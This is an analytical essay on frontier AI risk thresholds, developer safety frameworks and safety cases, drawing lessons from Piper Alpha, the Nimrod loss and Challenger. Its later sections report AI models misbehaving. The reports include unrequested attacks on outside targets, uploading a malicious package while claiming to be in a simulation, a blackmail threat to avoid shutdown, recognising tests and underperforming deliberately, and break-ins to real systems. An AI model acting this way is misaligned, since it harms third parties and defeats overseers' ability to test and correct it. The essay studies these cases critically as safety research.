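A capability threshold is easier to check, since testers can find out whether a model is able to diagnose failed experiments. But capability is only part of risk. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly considered whether a capability *could* lead to severe harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make a threshold too strict. It could also make a threshold too lax if many more people than expected try to misuse the model.

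They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. This seems sensible because it would at least show the public what level of risk a capability threshold is meant to prevent. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to choose the risk threshold, since someone has to weigh the benefits of AI for some people against the danger to others.

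### What the developers' frameworks require

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely mainly on capability thresholds. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, but they could define those thresholds by what a model can do instead of how much risk it poses.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. It is meant to prevent thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a much higher threshold than California's. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to such harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it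 must also have them during development. A group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also has a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company runs tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model has reached one, the company may release it only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

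Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and revised its thresholds in August. The February version covers help with chemical and biological weapons, opportunities for AI systems to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. It sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. It relies less than earlier versions on fixed safeguards for each level and more on regular reports in which Anthropic argues that the remaining risk is low enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions.

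None of these versions states a maximum probability of catastrophe, and none gives anyone outside the company a veto. Outside experts may test a model or comment on the evidence, but the company that would profit from releasing the model decides whether it is safe enough.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was the first of the three to release a model that it had placed at its highest cybersecurity level, Critical. As a precaution, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later.

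Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, with suitable tools but no human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

Under the framework, Astra's rating requires stronger safeguards but doesn't rule out release. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. OpenAI's decision to release Astra therefore depended on its confidence in these restrictions. If criminals make a million attempts to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, a thousand still succeed. The rating doesn't measure how many attempts are likely,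 how many would succeed, or how much harm they would do.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web, the model carried out an unrequested attack on a software supplier, against targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. This is good evidence that Astra without its safeguards was more dangerous than the earlier model, and blocking criminals' requests would not prevent attacks that nobody requested. But a simulation with safeguards removed can't show how often the released version would cause such harm.

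A regulator following HSE's approach would have asked OpenAI for that second figure. It would also have asked which further precautions the company had rejected and whether their cost was grossly disproportionate to the harm they would prevent. OpenAI could have answered the question about precautions even without a reliable probability, so ALARP is easier to apply to AI than a numerical limit.

### Changing the rules as models approach them

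A threshold set in advance is useful only if a company keeps to it when doing so hurts its business. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, promised to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Anthropic removed that promise from the February 2026 version. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped on its own while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that it had written its first policy expecting governments and other companies to adopt similar rules, which had happened only in part, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry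 should do.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told the magazine the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without clear lines, danger could rise gradually without triggering an alarm. Anthropic's point about unclear tests is a fair reason to rewrite a threshold, but a weaker reason to relax the requirements that apply when a model crosses it, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is usually a reason for more caution.

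The argument about competitors is stronger, because a pause by one careful company might leave less careful ones with the most capable models. Its strength depends on whether the others would carry on as before, and on how much the company's own progress pushes them to go faster. Any developer that isn't clearly ahead can make the same argument, so if all of them accept it, nobody pauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

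Smaller changes can matter too. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

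Developers need to revise their rules because they wrote the first ones when they knew much less about what their models would be able to do. A change raises little suspicion if it tightens a rule or if the company makes it long before any model is affected. A company that loosens a rule just before a model would have broken it owes a much better explanation.

HSE, by contrast, is reviewing its advice to inspectors on ALARP but does not intend to change the principles of its framework. Its task is easier, because chemical plants change slowly and HSE doesn't profit from them. It can also hold every company in Britain to the same standard, so an operator can't justify an intolerable risk by saying that a competitor takes greater ones. California lets developers change their own standards, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification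 within 30 days.

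## Safety cases and risk reports

A limit on risk only helps if somebody can show that a system stays within it. In several dangerous industries, the operator has to do this in a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to publish similar documents, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". Oil companies and air forces have used safety cases for longer, and their experience shows how safety cases can fail.

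### What a safety case contains

The hypothetical delivery company could write a safety case for its fuel depot. Its **claim** might be that the chance of an explosion is below 1 in 5,000 a year, HSE's guideline for an accident that kills 50 people. The **argument** is that petrol overflows only if the operator and the safety switch both fail during the same filling, and that different contractors maintain the gauge and the switch. The **evidence** is the failure records for both devices. Two of the **assumptions** are that the contractors don't make the same mistakes and that the company fills the tank 100 times a year.

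Under those assumptions, the chance of an explosion is about 1 in 10,000 a year, so the claim holds. If the company later fills the tank 200 times a year, the chance doubles to 1 in 5,000 and the claim fails, even though the equipment is unchanged. The company therefore has to state its assumptions and recheck them. Setting out the argument also lets a critic challenge a single step. An inspector might accept the failure records but doubt that the contractors are independent, because both send their staff on the same training course.

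### How Piper Alpha led to a legal duty

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing. When another pump failed, they started the one without its valve, and escaping gas exploded. The disaster killed 167 people. The platform had a permit system to stop anyone from starting equipment that was under repair, but staff often didn't follow it.

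Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found fault with the regulator as well as the operator. Inspectors had mostly checked offshore equipment against detailed rules, and one had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster. Cullen thought such visits too superficial to test how a company managed safety. In 1990 he recommended that operators be required to show the regulator that they had identified the possible causes of a major accident and controlled them. Large chemical sites on land had been under a similar duty since 1984. Regulations passed in 1992 made it a crime to run an offshore platform without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

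No British platform has had an accident on that scale since, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. If such accidents happened about once every 20 years before 1992 and the risk then stayed the same, there was still an 18% chance of having none in the next 34 years.

### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate.

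According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* blames BAE for leaving 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The danger of fire around the hot duct was on the list, but nobody had assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had not told the ministry how much work remained, and that QinetiQ should not have approved the work. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years.

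Consultants charged more than £3 million for the second version of the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He complained of excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the principles he proposed instead, including that a safety case should be succinct, easy to understand and written by the organisation itself.

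He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator it set up in response (UK MAA (2014)).

### Whether arguing for safety invites bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this **confirmation bias**. In an experiment published in 1960, Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Students tended to propose sets that fitted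 their first guess, such as 8, 10 and 12, and only six found the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Leveson would rather have analysts try to show that a system is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the writers can do this within the case. The writers can, for example, list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and must then answer each one or leave it visible to readers. The contractors' shared training course would be a defeater in the depot's case. Defenders also point out that engineers who follow detailed rules may be just as convinced that their system is safe, and that a written argument at least gives an inspector something to challenge.

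This is a good reply if the inspector challenges the safety case and can reject it. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft listed the fatal hazard as open and had an independent adviser, but neither prevented the accident.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic began writing risk reports as practice for future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

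Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. It deals with misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misalignment is the closest to a safety case, and mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model for internal use.

Anthropic's main concern is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions and so make a later disaster more likely. It lists eight ways this could happen, including undermining safety research and corrupting the training of later models. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic grades these quantities in words:

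| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm without safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Not graded separately | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Not graded separately | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

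Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, so Anthropic expects training or testing to reveal it. Tests might miss context-dependent misalignment, because it would appear only in particular circumstances.

Three more claims support the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine human oversight without being noticed. Claim 7 is that the list of eight dangers is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk from somebody deliberately making a model misaligned.

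Claim 1 matters most, because Anthropic often reasons that it would have noticed any serious misalignment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but is sceptical of the test evidence for it. He rejects Claim 6 because safeguards are unlikely to have dealt with pervasive misalignment that has escaped detection. If he is right, one failure of detection could make both Claim 3 and Claim 6 wrong, just as one mistake taught on the contractors' shared training course could disable both of the depot's safeguards.

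Mowshowitz also thinks Claim 7 is false. Answers to eight listed dangers are little help against a ninth, and the August report describes a danger that an earlier one had missed. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not work on platforms where contractors held 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic found no clear malicious use when it searched the conversations. But its February report had not considered these platforms a source of risk, as the Russian technology site iXBT points out in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

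Anthropic itself states four limitations. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Some context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

Taken together, the claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic rated it "low", one grade worse than in February. In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Allowing for a mistake in the argument is sensible, and Ord and colleagues recommend it for very small risks. But without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell how large the allowance is.

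### Whether weaker reasons add up to a stronger one

Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely":

1. Its experience with earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
2. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice. This suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
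3. It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced pervasive misalignment without anyone seeing signs of it.
4. The company's assessment of the finished models' behaviour suggests that it is "unlikely".

None of these reasons alone supports a conclusion this strong, but several weak pieces of evidence can do so together, as when four witnesses who have never met describe the same car. How much they strengthen the conclusion depends on whether they are independent of each other.

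Suppose "unlikely" means a 10% chance, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and someone with none of this evidence would put the chance of misalignment at 50%. As odds, these are 1 to 9, 3 to 7 and 1 to 1.

- **If the four reasons are independent**, the odds multiply: 1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/441. The chance of misalignment is about 0.2%.
- **If all four repeat the same evidence**, the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest, and the chance is still 10%.
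- **If the reasons are independent but share an assumption**, the chance is in between. Suppose that, after all the evidence, there is still a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, and that in this case the four reasons are worthless. The total is then 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%.

The third case seems closest to Anthropic's argument. The first reason explicitly relies on Claim 1, and the other three rely on people noticing any misalignment. Almost all of the 5% comes from the possibility that they wouldn't notice. A fifth reason of the same kind would hardly lower the 5%, but better evidence for Claim 1 would lower it a lot.

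The result also depends on the starting estimate. If someone would have put the chance of misalignment at 20% without any evidence, a reason that leaves it at 30% should alarm them. If they start from 20% and treat the four reasons as independent, the same grades give a chance of about 13%. Anthropic may have meant that each reason *lowers* the chance, but grades in words don't show by how much.

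The phrase "very unlikely" is also ambiguous. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for a chance of up to 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Both ranges include the 5% in the third case, so Anthropic's conclusion may well be reasonable. But a reader who took "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 would be relying on independence that the argument doesn't have.

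### When models recognise tests

Unlike crash-test engineers, AI developers have to worry that what they are testing will behave better because it is being tested. A model may pick up clues that a situation is artificial, which developers call **evaluation awareness**. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found it in some of its models and thinks it may be more common than researchers can detect. A model might also perform badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone told it to or to avoid closer monitoring.

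Passing a test can be much weaker evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model could recognise the test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, while a misaligned one that doesn't recognise it passes only 10% of the time. If a misaligned model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. But if it recognises the test 80% of the time and always passes when it does, it will pass 82% of the time overall, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8%. Repeating the test won't help much if the model recognises it every time.

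Developers respond partly by making tests more realistic and by estimating how often models recognise them. They can also study a model's internal workings or look at what it does in ordinary use. All these methods have gaps, but a model that recognises tests may not evade them all. Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence and argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the damage is greater in the cases that matter, because a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well when tested.

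A model can also claim to think that a real situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses an evaluation that the company had connected to the internet by mistake. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library, and repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the model had clear evidence that the situation was real, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model still attacked. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying that the model knew nobody would get hurt.

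Tests can also exaggerate danger. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute complained in 2025 that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. In an Anthropic study, a model threatened to reveal a man's affair to stop him from shutting it down, but the researchers had tried repeatedly to get it to blackmail him and had closed off its other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, replied that such demonstrations help people understand the risks. These demonstrations can show that a model is able to do something harmful, which is useful in a safety case, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

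### Safety cases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues. Anthropic's August report, by contrast, assesses models that already exist. OpenAI's rule would also apply earlier than the governance framework the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. That framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, its internal use of them.

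The proposed safety-case rule would change what happens when people disagree or the evidence is unclear, because somebody would have to argue for continuing rather than for stopping. In August, OpenAI decided to pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Without such a rule, somebody had to argue for that pause.

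Such a case would be difficult to write, because developers can't test abilities that a model hasn't acquired yet. They could extrapolate from smaller models, or divide the run into stages and make a new case before each one. The rule's value would also depend on who could reject the case. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But until a regulator can refuse permission, the company would be deciding whether its own case was good enough.

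David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has since resigned and says that the companies building AI aren't nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, which met the formal requirement without making anyone examine the aircraft closely.

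Google DeepMind already requires a safety case before some releases, and its researchers have published a simpler kind of argument than Anthropic's. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed 16 tests of whether a model can get around oversight and reason about its own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests almost certainly can't do severe harm by scheming, so developers don't need to settle the difficult question of what it wants. The argument no longer applies once a model passes the tests, and it assumes that a model that fails isn't doing so on purpose.

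### Who checks the argument

An offshore operator needs HSE to accept its safety case, but neither California nor the European Union requires anyone outside an AI company to accept its safety case before the company releases a model. Outside reviewers therefore depend heavily on the access that developers choose to give them.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on different terms. For a review in March 2026, METR had an unredacted copy of an earlier report on sabotage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment of the August report only on Anthropic's internal version, and described their work as "relatively lightweight" (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. However, they could not check the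 report against the underlying data.

METR had much better access when it reviewed the section on automated research. Its staff studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and found that the public report understated how much AI development was speeding up.

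Anthropic's threshold refers to progress at twice the rate from before AI helped with the research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. That range is too wide to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which is a reason a company shouldn't be the only judge of a borderline result.

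Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Both reasons are plausible, though citing commercial sensitivity also protects the company from embarrassment. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which a regulator or auditor could see details that the public can't. METR already had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, so it could at least tell readers what they were taking on trust.

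The reviewers are not entirely independent of the companies. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but developers give it free access to their models, and its work would be much harder without that access. METR has also tried to compare developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

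Outside review can help even before the reviewers reach a conclusion. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. While collecting material for METR, it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

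Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the August report. According to iXBT, the model's review described the report as mostly candid, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed and objected that the company had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Such a review takes little effort and can find omissions that people can then confirm, but approval from a model whose own alignment is in question would provide very little assurance.

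In September Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. McCandlish says that METR's November assessment began well before this commitment and is separate from it, so it doesn't show how embedded evaluators will work. Jurkovic and colleagues did their review without the access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators.

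On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An Illinois law, SB 315, will go further by requiring audits of frontier developers from 2028.

How useful these audits are will depend on what the auditors examine. Auditors can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests its framework requires and kept the records. It is much harder to judge whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous model, and auditors who check only compliance could approve a company whose safety case is wrong. Haddon-Cave's list of what had gone wrong with military safety cases included "audits of process only".

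## Why organisations fail to act on warnings

Before many disasters, people inside the organisation noticed the danger and reported it, but the organisation carried on as usual. In a 2004 book, Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins of Harvard Business School called such a disaster a **predictable surprise**, one that leaders had enough information to foresee but failed to prevent. One of their examples is the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials had known for years that airport security was weak, and airlines had resisted paying to improve it.

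### Where a warning gets lost

Leaders can't foresee everything. According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, Bazerman and Watkins think leaders need recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation to avoid the disasters that are foreseeable. Suppose a technician at the delivery company's fuel depot notices that the safety switch has become slow to respond.

1. **Recognition.** Somebody has to see that the slow switch is a sign of danger. The technician's supervisor may think it is just old.
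2. **Prioritisation.** The depot manager may accept that the switch is dangerous but put it below a late delivery on her list.
3. **Mobilisation.** Everyone may agree that the switch is urgent, and the depot may still keep filling its tank because head office hasn't approved the cost of stopping.

A warning leads to action only if it gets through all three stages. If 70% of the serious warnings that reach each stage get through it, about a third lead to action.

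A surprise can easily seem predictable afterwards. Investigators look for the warnings that came before a disaster and seldom count similar ones that came to nothing. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that telling people how a historical episode ended made them think that ending had been more likely all along. A fair way to judge a manager is by whether she acted sensibly on what she knew at the time. Acting sensibly can mean stopping work for many warnings that turn out to be false.

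Suppose closing the depot for a day to check the switch costs $50,000, and an explosion would do $800 million of damage. Closing is worthwhile if it removes more than a 1 in 16,000 chance of an explosion. At odds like these, a manager who closes the depot will almost always look as if she wasted the money, because there would have been no explosion anyway. The owners also have less reason to close it than the neighbours. They can't lose more than the $300 million the company is worth, so for them closing pays only if it removes more than a 1 in 6,000 chance.

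### Learning about risk from uneventful experience

People who learn about a risk from experience may treat it differently from people who read the odds. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students in Israel chose between gambles for small amounts of money. Half the students read the possible results and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for real.

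One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, a gamble that is slightly worse on average. Of the 25 students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of the 25 who had learned by clicking. Over all six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare events.

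Hertwig and colleagues offered two explanations. First, the students took few samples, typically 15 for both buttons together, so many of them rarely or never saw the rare result. All 12 students who had seen the 32-point loss less often than its true probability predicted took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Second, the students seemed to give more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's samples correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

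In *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the data and concluded that small samples explained almost the whole effect. They also repeated the clicking experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, so they seemed to understand their evidence well but to have too little of it. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) replied that people underweight rare events even when sampling error can't be the reason.

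An organisation's own history is also a small sample, so its managers could make this mistake whichever side is right. If Fox and Hadar are right, pooling records with other organisations should largely correct it. If Barron and Ursino are right, managers with a longer record might still act as if the rare event didn't matter. The experiments were very different from catastrophes, since the rarest event had a 2.5% chance and the largest prize was 64 cents.

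### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss should be the best warning an organisation can get, because it shows how a disaster could happen without the harm of one. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people treat near misses as warnings. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck, and in a third the spacecraft was lost.

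The manager made the same decisions every time, but people rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. They judged him largely by the result. An organisation that promotes managers this way will reward some of them for being lucky.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to choose between a safer option and a riskier one. In one of these experiments, everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008, *Electronic Companion—“How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk”*). People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. The danger felt smaller to them, though they didn't necessarily think failure had become less probable.

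Such a reaction can be rational. If a tank survives a flood, its owner has learned something about how strong it is. But if the depot's inspector finds that the safety switch has been broken for 50 fillings, the company has avoided an explosion largely by luck and has learned little about the switch.

The effect also depends on how people describe the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms at oil rigs. People became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that *didn't* happen, and took more precautions when they saw it as one that *almost* happened. Describing near misses as disasters that almost happened may therefore be an inexpensive remedy, though choosing a precaution in an experiment is easier than paying for one. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* describes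 experiments on pigeons and people that failed to support a different near-miss effect, the idea that nearly winning keeps gamblers playing. Those results don't count against Dillon and Tinsley, who studied near disasters.

### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's sections. Hot gas had damaged some of these rings on earlier flights, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing, so they recommended waiting until the joints reached 12°C, the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

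NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". The four senior managers voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

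The engineers had evidence, but nobody presented it clearly. During the discussion, people compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, but left out the undamaged flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage.

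The warning was therefore partly lost at recognition, but it also failed at mobilisation. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard that Thiokol's engineers had advised against it. The engineers also had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe. OpenAI's proposed safety-case rule would keep the normal requirement to show safety.

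### The normalisation of deviance

Engineers first found a damaged O-ring in 1981, after the space shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for any damage, so this should have been alarming. They studied it and concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, so flights continued. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the **normalisation of deviance** in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). An organisation departs from its standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the new standard. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had followed the rules at each step and hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In her account, so many small decisions had made the damage seem normal that the engineers' last-minute objection looked weak.

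The presidential commission put more weight on commercial pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. The two accounts are compatible, since such pressure is harder to resist when a danger already seems ordinary. But Vaughan's account is more worrying, because replacing reckless managers with careful ones wouldn't solve the problem she describes.

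The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. The working engineers generally said about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman also objected to the claim that an O-ring burned only a third of the way through showed a "safety factor of three". The rings weren't designed to burn at all, so any burning meant that the engineers didn't fully understand the joint.

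By January 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a spacecraft. If the risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance of such a record, so it barely helped to show whether the engineers or the managers were right. Like Hertwig's students, the managers had probably seen too few trials to encounter the rare event.

### Foam strikes before Columbia

NASA redesigned the joints and resumed flights in September 1988. The danger that destroyed Columbia came from a different part of the shuttle. Insulating foam kept breaking off the large fuel tank during launch, even though the original specification allowed no debris to hit the orbiter, which carried the crew. Foam had hit the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Each time the orbiter returned safely, and NASA came to treat foam damage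 mainly as a maintenance problem.

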